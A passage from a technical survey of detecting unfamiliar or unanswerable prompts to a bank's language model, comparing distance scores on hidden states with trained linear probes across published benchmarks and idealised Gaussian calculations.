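On far shift, even the smallest model had almost no room for improvement. On near shift, the largest model was clearly the best, but most of the gain came between 30B and 65B. With only one model above 30B, it is hard to know whether near-shift detection keeps improving with size or whether something else about the 65B model helped. A current 8B model has also been trained on far more data than LLaMA-7B, which came out in 2023, so these figures may underestimate what the bank would get from Llama-3-8B.

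A larger model helped with far shift too when the familiar texts were short. With SST-2 as the reference set, a frozen RoBERTa-large accepted 15.2% of the unfamiliar texts with the Mahalanobis distance and 41.4% with cosine, while LLaMA-7B accepted 0% and 0.6%. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, both models detected unfamiliar texts almost perfectly.

Liu and colleagues also tried two scores based on how confidently the model names a class, but these were unreliable without fine-tuning. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.905 on SST-2 but 0.441 on 20 Newsgroups, which is worse than guessing. A frozen model often doesn't produce a class name, so its probabilities for class names carry little information. The distance scores don't have this problem because they don't depend on the model's answer.

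The Mahalanobis distance did surprisingly well on SST-2, given how little data there was to estimate the covariance matrix. Liu and colleagues computed their scores from the validation set, which has 872 sentences in the standard version of SST-2. The activations for these sentences span at most about 870 of the 4,096 directions in LLaMA-7B. If they used the standard version, the unfamiliar texts must have differed strongly even within those directions. Far shift may therefore be a forgiving test of a covariance estimate, and the good result is only weak evidence that the same estimate would work on near shift.

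### Small reference sets and 8-bit numbers

The failure of the Mahalanobis distance with one example per class, described earlier, comes from a larger experiment. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write out the class name, using 1, 5 or 10 examples per class or the full training set. The Mahalanobis distance needed many more examples to catch up with the cosine score:

| Reference set | Score | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | All |
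|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (far) | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| SST-2 (far) | Cosine | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Banking (near) | Mahalanobis | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 0.958 |
| Banking (near) | Cosine | 0.905 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.964 |

The experiment reduced the training data and the reference set together, so the rise along each row combines both effects. The gap between the two scores in a column is easier to interpret because both use the same model and the same examples. The cosine score is the better starting point for a bank with only a few dozen questions, but with one example per class it still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar banking requests at the 95% threshold.

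Fine-tuning on the full data cut the FPR95 on banking requests from 56.8% to 23.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 58.7% to 14.7% for cosine. That is slightly better than the frozen 65B model. To detect near shift, an operator can therefore run a much larger model or fine-tune a small one, but fine-tuning needs questions labelled by intent.

To save memory, many operators store a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16. With SST-2 as the reference set, this lowered the cosine score's AUROC on the frozen LLaMA-7B from 0.987 to 0.960, a slightly smaller drop than the one given earlier for the Mahalanobis distance. The test covers only one model and one reference set, and it excludes the 4-bit formats that are now common. The bank should at least compute its reference vectors in the same format it uses for live prompts, since a change of format could shift the vectors and increase the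 distance.

### Does isotropy explain the cosine score?

Liu and colleagues credit the cosine score's good results to LLaMA's low anisotropy, and even call its vectors isotropic. In LLaMA-7B, the average cosine between two requests was 0.47 on CLINC150, 0.55 on the banking requests and 0.53 on the travel requests. In RoBERTa-large, it was about 0.999 on all three.

LLaMA's vectors are therefore much less crowded than RoBERTa's, but calling them isotropic is an overstatement. In an isotropic space, the average cosine would be near 0. For vectors scaled to length 1, the squared length of the mean roughly equals the average cosine, so about half of each LLaMA vector's squared length comes from a component that all the requests share.

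Some evidence fits the explanation. With SST-2 as the reference set and no fine-tuning, RoBERTa's cosine score (0.919) was clearly worse than its Mahalanobis distance (0.971), whereas LLaMA's two scores were almost equal. One would expect this if a shared component made RoBERTa's angles less informative, because the Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean and so removes that component.

But RoBERTa's narrow cone can't explain most of LLaMA's advantage on near shift. After fine-tuning on the full banking data, RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.793 with cosine distance and 0.821 with Mahalanobis distance, while LLaMA reached 0.964 and 0.958. If the covariance estimate is sound, neither a shared component nor a stretched space changes the Mahalanobis distance, so the cone doesn't explain the 0.137 gap with that score. A simpler explanation is that RoBERTa's vectors contain less information about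 differences such as the one between a bank balance and a bill balance. RoBERTa often confused these two intents, while LLaMA usually did not.

A narrow cone doesn't rule out a good cosine score either. The frozen RoBERTa-large reached 0.998 with cosine on 20 Newsgroups. A proper test of the explanation would remove the shared component from RoBERTa's vectors and measure how much the cosine score improves.

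### Newer embeddings and more detectors

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. Xiao and Fan built 12 test sets from eight collections of news, emails, film reviews, text messages, paper abstracts and Wikipedia entries. In most test sets, the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the same collection and differ only in class, so the benchmark largely tests near shift. They turned each text into a vector in 33 ways and ran ten detectors on each version.

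The vectors came from two older methods (GloVe and BERT), three commercial embedding models from OpenAI, and LLaMA-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For the last three, Xiao and Fan used hidden states from versions that other researchers had trained further to produce text embeddings. For these models, they compared the final token's vector with a plain average and a weighted average over all tokens. The final token's vector did better in most cases, which supports the usual practice of using it for decoder-only models.

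The table shows six of the detectors, with AUROCs averaged over the 12 test sets. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the familiar vectors. The local outlier factor compares the density of vectors around a given vector with the density around its neighbours. The other three train a neural network on the familiar vectors. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and rebuild them, and its score is the error in rebuilding a new vector.

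| Detector | Average over all 33 embeddings | With the best embedding for each test set |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (*k* = 3) | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| One-class SVM | 0.747 | 0.897 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.783 | 0.882 |
| Autoencoder (neural) | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| DPAD (neural) | 0.751 | 0.873 |
| Deep SVDD (neural) | 0.701 | 0.850 |

Xiao and Fan conclude that nearest neighbours perform best on average and that the neural detectors have no advantage over the simple ones. Nearest neighbours lead only when each detector gets its best embedding, which an operator can't identify without labelled unfamiliar texts. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder and the local outlier factor are slightly ahead. The conclusion about neural detectors is better supported, because the differences between the top detectors are small in both columns. The choice of embedding matters far more. With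 the neighbour score, it accounts for the difference between 0.777 and 0.907. The benchmark doesn't include the Mahalanobis distance, so it doesn't show how that compares with nearest neighbours.

The kind of difference between the classes mattered most. Averaged over embeddings, the neighbour score was between 0.84 and 0.95 when the classes were Wikipedia entries on different subjects, but only 0.568 when the familiar texts were positive film reviews and the unfamiliar ones were negative. The average was 0.594 when the unfamiliar texts were the "for sale" posts in 20 Newsgroups and the familiar ones were the posts on the other 19 topics, although RoBERTa separated 20 Newsgroups as a whole perfectly from six other datasets.

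The OpenAI results are the relevant ones for a bank that uses a closed model and needs a separate embedding model. Averaged over detectors, the three OpenAI models did about as well on Wikipedia subjects as the adapted open models. On text-message spam, the OpenAI models scored between 0.58 and 0.78, while the final-token vector of the best-trained Llama-3 version scored 0.91. No embedding scored highest on every test set.

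Xiao and Fan also put 100 familiar texts in the prompt of an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B and asked it to rate how abnormal each new text was. The average AUROC was 0.559 for Mistral and 0.546 for Llama-3, compared with 0.792 and 0.768 for the neighbour score on embeddings from the same model families. The exception was sentiment, where asking Mistral gave 0.821 on SST-2, compared with 0.537 for the neighbour score. A model can evidently detect a difference that hardly affects the distances between its embeddings. Both models are small by current standards, and a frontier model would probably do much better but cost more per prompt.

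### Length, format and style

The claim that frozen models are near perfect at detecting other domains rests on pairs of datasets that differ in much more than domain. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) describes a standard benchmark that combines datasets for sentiment, topic classification, question answering, translation and logical inference. For any pair of datasets, it treats one as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. The datasets also differ in format. Newsgroup posts are whole messages, often with signatures and quoted replies, while Multi30K consists of one-line image captions and MNLI of two sentences joined together. A detector could separate these by format without representing their subject matter.

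*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) calls such differences background shift, in contrast to semantic shift, which affects the features that determine a text's class. One of its background shifts changes only the length of a sentence, by adding the phrase "and true is true" five times.

Comparing the distance with a simple word count would show how much of the near-perfect result comes from length. Uppaal and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared it with classifier confidence instead. The closest available substitute for a word count is the probability that a language model assigns to a whole text, which *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports for the same pairs of datasets. Each additional token multiplies this probability by a number below 1, so long texts almost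 always get a lower value. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the log-probability is about −60 for a 20-token sentence and about −900 for a 300-token post.

With Llama-2-7B and 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, this score had an AUROC of 0.008 on SST-2, 0.063 on RTE and 0.755 on IMDB. Reversing the score's sign would give 0.992 on SST-2 and 0.937 on RTE. The most likely reason is length. SST-2 sentences are short, so they get a much higher probability than newsgroup posts. IMDB reviews are long, so probability separates them from the posts less well. Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of length separately, and other differences in style could contribute.

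A crude score of this kind thus nearly matches the perfect result on SST-2. The distances do reflect more than length, because on IMDB, where length helps least, RoBERTa still reached 0.988 with neighbours and 0.990 with the Mahalanobis distance. But IMDB, the only one of the seven unfamiliar sets made up of long texts, was also the only one on which the frozen model made any errors at the 95% threshold.

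Even a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can detect the difference between such datasets. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) fitted one to check that its unfamiliar test sets were different enough from the training data, and the model predicted the unfamiliar texts much worse in all cases. This compares whole datasets and doesn't give an AUROC for single texts, but it suggests that far-shift benchmarks leave a large model little room to improve on simple methods.

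With IMDB as the reference set and SST-2 as the unfamiliar set, the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 0.4% of the SST-2 sentences. Both datasets consist of film reviews, but IMDB's are long and SST-2's are single sentences. This supports the earlier warning that a detector whose reference set consists of short questions may flag long but legitimate messages, such as a four-paragraph complaint about a card fee.

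Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, controlled for length by sorting texts into token-count bins and drawing equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts from each bin. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B. One score, which measures how token vectors spread and drift across the layers, had an AUROC of 0.919 on text-message spam before this matching and 0.530 after it. On jailbreak prompts, it fell from 0.836 to 0.455. A second score, which compares distances between embeddings, fell less, from 0.890 to 0.828 on spam and from 0.839 to 0.626 on jailbreaks.

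Saghir's own score, a Mahalanobis distance over nine numbers that summarise how the hidden states change between layers, rose after length matching, from 0.828 to 0.848 on spam and from 0.765 to 0.850 on jailbreaks. Length therefore doesn't explain every good result, but one can't tell in advance which results it explains. Matching also discards texts with no counterpart of similar length. For Saghir's score, only 30% of the valid spam inputs remained.

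These tests cover models of up to 4 billion weights and scores other than the plain distance between hidden states, and they leave out the classic far-shift pairs. The bank could still copy the procedure by collecting off-topic questions as short as its customers' usual ones, adding some long messages about cards and fees, and computing the AUROC within each length bin.

### When unfamiliar prompts score as more familiar

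After length matching, a second problem appeared on two of Saghir's four main tasks, toxic chat messages and hateful tweets. The unfamiliar texts tended to get smaller distances than the familiar ones, with AUROCs of 0.457 and 0.444 on held-out texts. A small classifier trained on labelled examples of the same nine numbers reached 0.656 and 0.644, so the numbers did contain information that could separate the two groups.

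The average squared distance of any group of prompts has two parts:

average *d*² = (*ν* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*ν* − *μ*) + trace(*S*⁻¹*C*)

Here *ν* is the group's mean, *C* is its covariance matrix, and *μ* and *S* come from the reference set. The first part measures how far the group's mean is from the reference mean, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around its own mean. The mean of the hateful tweets was farther from the reference mean than that of the harmless tweets, which added 0.38 to the hateful tweets' average squared distance. But the hateful tweets also spread less around their mean, which subtracted 2.08.

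This matters more in thousands of dimensions. Suppose the covariance is known exactly and the bank receives a batch of off-topic prompts written from one template, with 5% less variance than customer questions in every direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the lower variance reduces their average squared distance by about 205. Their centre must then lie more than 14 standard deviations from the reference mean for the batch to score as more unfamiliar than customer questions on average. Far-shift datasets apparently exceed that distance easily, but a subtler group might not.

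Saghir tested the explanation by moving the unfamiliar points away from or towards their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic messages and from 0.444 to 0.545 on hateful tweets. On spam, where the unfamiliar group had been more spread out, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. A difference in spread can therefore raise or lower the AUROC, depending on the task. An operator can't apply the correction, because it requires knowing which prompts are unfamiliar.

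Other scores can be reversed too. On ironic tweets, with ordinary tweets as the reference set, Saghir's distance had an AUROC of 0.435, and a score based on the tenth-nearest neighbour also ranked the groups backwards. Ganguly and colleagues found something similar when they applied standard scores to text embeddings as baselines for their own safety detector. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC as low as 0.22 on one benchmark. The neighbour score did better, with an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.84 on toxic content, but catching 95% of the harmful prompts typically meant flagging more than 80% of the safe ones.

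Saghir also scored ten other datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, news topics and product reviews, and none of the rankings was clearly backward. AUROC was clearly above 0.5 on five of them and too close to 0.5 to call on the other five. The highest value, 0.792, was for Wikipedia entries on unfamiliar subjects. After length matching, a small model's distance score could therefore separate subjects reasonably well, but its AUROC was well below the near-perfect figures on the far-shift pairs.

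## Unanswerable questions on familiar topics

Distance scores work best when unfamiliar prompts differ from the reference set in subject or format, but many unanswerable questions differ in neither. For example, a customer who asks for the overdraft rate on 1 March 2031 uses almost the same words as one who asks for today's rate.

### Why a question may have no answer

Sometimes the passage supplied with a question doesn't contain the answer. SQuAD 2.0, a well-known test of such cases, adds over 50,000 unanswerable questions to the SQuAD reading-comprehension dataset (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018, *Know What You Don't Know*). One of them, quoted in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage mentions the treaty but doesn't name it.

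Unanswerable questions on familiar topics should have activations very close to those of answerable ones. *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) matched answerable and unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions on the same paragraph, which gave 20,240 pairs. The questions in a pair differed by only 3.5 insertions, deletions or substitutions on average. Each question was matched with its closest partner, so a typical answerable and unanswerable question on the same paragraph would differ more. Mean pooling dilutes even the difference between matched questions. If a 140-token passage comes before a 12-token question, a decoder-only model computes the same vectors for the passage whichever question follows, so 92% of the vectors in the average are identical.

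Benchmark builders deliberately remove the distance between unanswerable and answerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that in earlier datasets, where software had generated the unanswerable questions, a model could identify them by their style without checking whether the passage held the answer. They therefore asked crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions that looked like answerable ones. A strong system of the time scored 86% on the original SQuAD and 66% on the version that included the new questions. Kamath and colleagues later concluded that identifying these questions is a very different task from abstaining on unfamiliar data, because the unanswerable questions look so similar to the answerable ones.

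Other questions have no known answer, whatever passage one supplies, such as what the overdraft rate will be in 2031. SelfAware, a 2023 collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, is a common test of this kind. Its two groups come from different sources, and its unanswerable questions are often philosophical. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a classifier on only the words in each question, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87. The activations for the two groups are therefore probably some distance apart, but a detector that relies on this distance may only be detecting philosophical questions.

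A question can also rest on a false premise, such as "Why does the bank change my PIN every month?" when the bank doesn't. CREPE collects questions from a Reddit forum, and about a quarter contain a false premise. On these questions, Wagner's word-based classifier reached only 0.59, so wording barely distinguishes those with false premises from sound ones. The activations for the two kinds of question probably lie close together.

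The answer may also be a matter of opinion, as in "Is it fair to charge people for being overdrawn?" Words such as "fair" are rare in routine banking questions and might shift the prompt's activations a little, but the subject is still banking. A prompt like this would probably score as slightly unusual, much lower than the ibuprofen question.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) adds questions whose answers may have changed since the model was trained and questions that leave out a necessary detail. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without the dog's weight. Leaving out a detail need not change a question's subject or style, so such questions should also be close to answerable ones. The way a dataset is built can still create a distance. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable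 maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question of an existing problem. These questions are much shorter than the originals, so a distance score might separate the two by length alone.

### Tests of untrained distances

Published tests of an untrained distance on unanswerable questions appear to be rare. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, ran one with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The prompts came in matched pairs that differed in one element:

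- 50 maths pairs, such as the next prime number after 29 and the next prime number after the largest prime number
- 30 pairs about Python code, such as the largest item in a list of numbers and the largest item in an empty list
- 10 pairs about facts, such as the capital of France and the capital of France in 2050

Du averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens of the prompt and subtracted the mean over all prompts in the run. The score was one minus the cosine between the resulting vector and the mean vector of the answerable prompts of the same form. The table gives the range over the three models.

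| Prompts | AUROC | Average distance, unanswerable minus answerable | Chance of such a gap if answerability made no difference (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.37 to 0.39 | under 0.0001 in all three models |
| Code | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.29 to 0.41 | 0.008 for Qwen, 0.11 and 0.16 for the others |
| Facts | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.36 to 0.57 |

The AUROCs are too high, because the answerable prompts that Du scored are the same ones that define the mean vector. This is the bias in favour of reference prompts again. If *n* answerable prompts have an average cosine of *s* with their own mean, and their vectors have similar lengths, a new answerable prompt will lie farther away by about

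(1 − *s*²) / ((*n* − 1) *s*)

For the fact questions in Llama, *s* was 0.674 and *n* was 10, which gives a correction of 0.09. The measured gap between answerable and unanswerable questions was 0.08, so a new answerable question would probably score about the same as an unanswerable one. For the maths questions, the correction is only about 0.06, much smaller than the gap of 0.38.

Subtracting the mean adds another bias to the code test. If the run contained only the 60 code prompts, half of them answerable, then subtracting their mean places the average answerable prompt exactly opposite the average unanswerable one. Randomly assigned labels would then produce a gap of about 0.26, most of the gap Du measured in Llama and Mistral.

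The *p* values are more reliable than the AUROCs because Du calculated them by shuffling the labels thousands of times and recomputing the mean vector each time, so the shuffled data have the same biases as the real data. By this test, the distance detects unanswerable maths questions in all three models, unanswerable code questions only in Qwen, and unanswerable fact questions in none. The test on fact questions used ten pairs, which Du argues were enough because the maths effect was already significant with ten, but it could have missed an effect smaller than the one in maths.

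Even the maths result may reflect wording more than answerability. In all three models, the same 19 of the 50 unanswerable maths questions were closer to the mean of the fact questions than to the mean of the maths questions. One of them, "What is 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter?", is partly a general-knowledge question and has an answer on any given date. Du also measured the gap layer by layer on 20 of the pairs and found that it peaked at about 1 between layers 2 and 5, then fell to between 0.44 and 0.48 in the last layer. Early layers mainly capture word patterns, so the early peak fits the wording explanation. Du lists unusual wording among the possible causes that the experiment could not exclude.

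The overdraft question about 2031 has the same form as the question about the capital of France in 2050, so on this evidence the bank has no reason to expect a cosine distance to flag it as unanswerable.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, measured distances on the model's answers instead of its prompts. One of their four tasks consists of questions about things that don't exist, and they wanted to detect answers that accepted the false premise instead of rejecting it. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, estimated the mean and covariance from 1,000 training examples, and tested on 2,000 more.

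The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.18 for Llama-2-7B, so the bad answers usually had smaller distances than the good ones. The average over all three models was 0.35, which implies about 0.6 for the third, Llama-2-13B. Relative Mahalanobis distance was no better, at 0.21 for Mistral-7B and 0.18 for Llama-2-7B. Claim-conditioned probability, a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, reached 0.71 and 0.64 for the same two models.

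Agnimo and colleagues suggest that an invented answer may not look unusual because the same model writes it. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one near 0.2. Answer length may explain the further drop. Answers that accepted the premise tended to be longer, and their token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.57 for Llama-2-7B. An average over more tokens varies less, so the vector of a long answer tends to lie closer to the reference mean. They did not test whether length affects the distance scores in this way.

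Neither study used a nearest-neighbour score or tested on SQuAD 2.0 or SelfAware, so it is still unknown how well the standard distance scores work on those two benchmarks.

### "Two Axes of LLM Abstention"

Wagner asked whether a model's hidden states distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable questions the model gets wrong. Wagner tested five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware. Each model answered 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, except Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 120 of each. Wagner sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

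The hidden states came from the last token of the prompt, at 40%, 60% and 80% of the model's depth. Wagner trained a linear classifier on these vectors to predict whether a question was answerable, and another to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. Two more classifiers made the same predictions from the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its answer and the uncertainty of its first token. The table gives the AUROCs on held-out questions.

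| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Answerability, from hidden states | Correctness, from hidden states | Answerability, from confidence | Correctness, from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
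| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The hidden states predicted answerability almost perfectly in every model. They predicted correctness poorly in the two smallest models and well in models with 7 billion or more weights. The correctness figures are rough because the models got few questions right. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.75, which includes chance level.

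The answerability classifier grouped answerable questions that the model got wrong with those it got right. On a standardised scale in Llama-3.1-8B, the wrongly answered questions scored 0.12 below the correctly answered ones and 1.67 above the unanswerable ones. Training could have produced this grouping, since both kinds of answerable question had the same label. Wagner therefore trained another version only on correctly answered and unanswerable questions. It still separated the wrongly answered questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but its AUROC for separating them from the correctly answered ones was only 0.60 to 0.70.

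So an answerability classifier at the bank would probably let through the question about 47 days of compound interest, whether or not the model can do the arithmetic. Confidence, by contrast, often distinguished right answers from wrong ones but hardly distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions.

These classifiers were trained on labelled examples of both kinds of question, so their AUROCs show what information the hidden states contain, not how well distance from answerable questions would separate them. Unlike a distance score, training can pick out the few directions that matter. Wagner did not compute a distance score.

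The high AUROC also doesn't mean that the hidden states represent answerability as such, since the words alone were enough for an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware. In Gemma 2 2B, Wagner found that a classifier trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of 0.76 at telling questions about invented countries from the same questions about real ones. A classifier trained on the country questions had an AUROC of 0.64 on SelfAware. Something general about answerability therefore carries over, though much less than the SelfAware figures suggest. Lavi and colleagues had already found that trained directions carry over between datasets, as had *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023).

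The second check used 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE. The hidden-state classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone and 0.50 to 0.58 for confidence. A simpler method, which uses the difference between the two groups' average vectors as a direction, scored slightly higher at 0.74 to 0.78, but it also needs labels. If trained methods score no higher than this on false premises, an untrained distance score would probably be close to chance.

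Wagner also tested identically worded questions about real countries, some too obscure for the model to know reliably. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states identified questions about the obscure countries with an AUROC of 0.80 for capitals and 0.87 for official languages, while measures based on the output were near 0.5. These questions have answers, so the result concerns gaps in the model's knowledge. The sets are small, with 59 question groups on capitals and 28 on languages.

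Wagner also combined the two scores in a rule that answers only if both the answerability score and the confidence are above their thresholds. The rule had to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones that the model got wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 12 of the 16 test questions that the model got right, compared with 5 for a threshold on confidence alone under the same limits and 13 for a single score fitted to both signals. Sixteen questions is a very small sample. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold rule passed the statistical check for both limits in 68 splits with Llama-3.1-8B and in 18 with Gemma 2 2B.

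### How often models decline by themselves

Operators would have less need for a distance score if models reliably recognised unanswerable questions and said so. AbstentionBench tests whether they do, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as abstention if it expressed a lack of knowledge, added caveats or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

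The evaluation covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. How often models abstained on unanswerable questions depended on the dataset, ranging from nearly always on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing context. Larger models weren't noticeably better at abstaining. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights abstained about as often as the version with 8 billion.

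Training models to reason at length made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found an average drop of 24% when they compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the models they were built from. Abstention also dropped on questions in maths and science, the subjects reasoning models are trained on. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, it answered more questions correctly but did not abstain more often, and on one set of maths problems it abstained less. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. A system prompt listing situations in which the model should not answer increased abstention, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

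Instructions can also make a model reject sound questions. On CREPE, Llama-3.1-8B never challenged a false premise under an ordinary prompt. When Wagner asked it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% and 78% respectively, so it couldn't tell the two apart. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the trained hidden-state classifier rated most suspicious, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

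In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied why reasoning models fail to abstain. They gave five open models maths problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math, an existing dataset of ordinary problems made unanswerable by, for example, deleting key information. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or was unsolvable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the worst of the five, abstained on only 17% of the problems, and Qwen3-14B, the best, on 54%. When the models failed to abstain, they either made up the missing information (in one case, a $9.99 handling charge) or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

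They then interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and asked the model for its answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one of these points. Many models could also explain what was wrong with the problem when asked why it was unanswerable, even when they had answered it. These explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the wording of the request already reveals that the problem has no answer.

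The study's other evidence doesn't have this weakness. Linear classifiers trained on the models' activations during reasoning could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, and their accuracy exceeded 80% in most models by the end of the reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues used such signals to decide when to steer the model towards abstaining. This raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 66.6% to 65.0%.

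The classifiers' accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on. A distance score computed at the last token of the prompt can't use anything the model works out later. For problems where the missing information only becomes apparent during the calculation, the hidden states would have to be scored against the bank while the model reasons.

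## Distance scores against trained probes

In Wagner's experiments, classifiers trained on hidden states identified unanswerable questions almost perfectly, while untrained distances have done poorly on similar questions. But the classifiers needed labelled examples, and a bank can only label the kinds of failure it anticipates. How much the labels help depends on how far the prompts it wants to catch are from familiar ones, and on whether future prompts resemble the labelled ones.

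### Training a probe

Suppose the bank wants to catch questions that its help articles don't answer. It collects 1,000 questions labeled answerable and 1,000 labeled unanswerable, and runs each through the model with the relevant article. For each, it stores the hidden state from one layer and one token position. A linear probe scores a prompt by a weighted sum of the hidden state's 4,096 coordinates, *w*·*x*, and training sets the weights.

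The usual method is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability that the question is unanswerable:

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −log *p* over the unanswerable questions and −log(1 − *p*) over the answerable ones, plus a penalty on large weights. With 2,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, some choice of weights nearly always separates the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's accuracy on its own training questions therefore doesn't show whether it works, and the bank has to test it on other questions.

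A simpler method subtracts the average vector of the answerable questions from that of the unanswerable ones. The score is how far a new vector extends along this difference of means, *v*:

score(*x*) = *v*·*x* / ‖*v*‖

The difference of means needs no fitting, but it ignores how much each coordinate varies. Suppose the two groups differ by 10 in a coordinate with a variance of 100 and by 1 in an uncorrelated coordinate with a variance of 1. Each coordinate separates the groups by one standard deviation, so the probe should rely on both equally. The difference of means gives them weights of 10 and 1, so the score depends almost entirely on the first coordinate, and the AUROC is 0.76. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's variance gives weights of 0.1 and 1 and an AUROC of 0.84. Logistic regression finds weights close to these with enough examples.

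Both methods return one number per prompt, as a distance score does, and the bank compares it with a threshold.

### An idealised comparison

A calculation with Gaussian groups shows when labels help most. It assumes that familiar and unfamiliar prompts form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance matrix *S*, that *S* and both means are known exactly, and that future unfamiliar prompts come from the same cloud as the labelled ones. Real prompts satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. Let *Δ* be the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, *μ* and *ν*:

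*Δ*² = (*ν* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*ν* − *μ*)

The best linear probe has the weights *S*⁻¹(*ν* − *μ*). Along that direction the two means lie *Δ* standard deviations apart. The score of a random unfamiliar prompt minus that of a random familiar one then has a mean of *Δ* and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC of the best probe = Φ(*Δ*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the textbook proofs of this formula and of the best weights.

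The squared Mahalanobis distance from the familiar mean adds up *D* squared deviations, one for each of the *D* coordinates. For familiar prompts it has a mean of *D* and a variance of 2*D*. For unfamiliar prompts the mean is *D* + *Δ*² and the variance is 2*D* + 4*Δ*². In high dimensions both distributions are nearly normal, which gives

AUROC of the distance ≈ Φ(*Δ*² / √(4*D* + 4*Δ*²))

| Separation *Δ* | Best probe | Distance, 4,096 coordinates | Distance, 50 directions that contain the whole shift |
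|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

At a separation of 3, the probe is nearly perfect and the distance score is hardly better than guessing, because the shift adds only 9 to a squared distance that varies by about 90 from one familiar prompt to the next. The distance score needs a separation of about 13 to reach an AUROC of 0.9, while the probe needs only 1.8.

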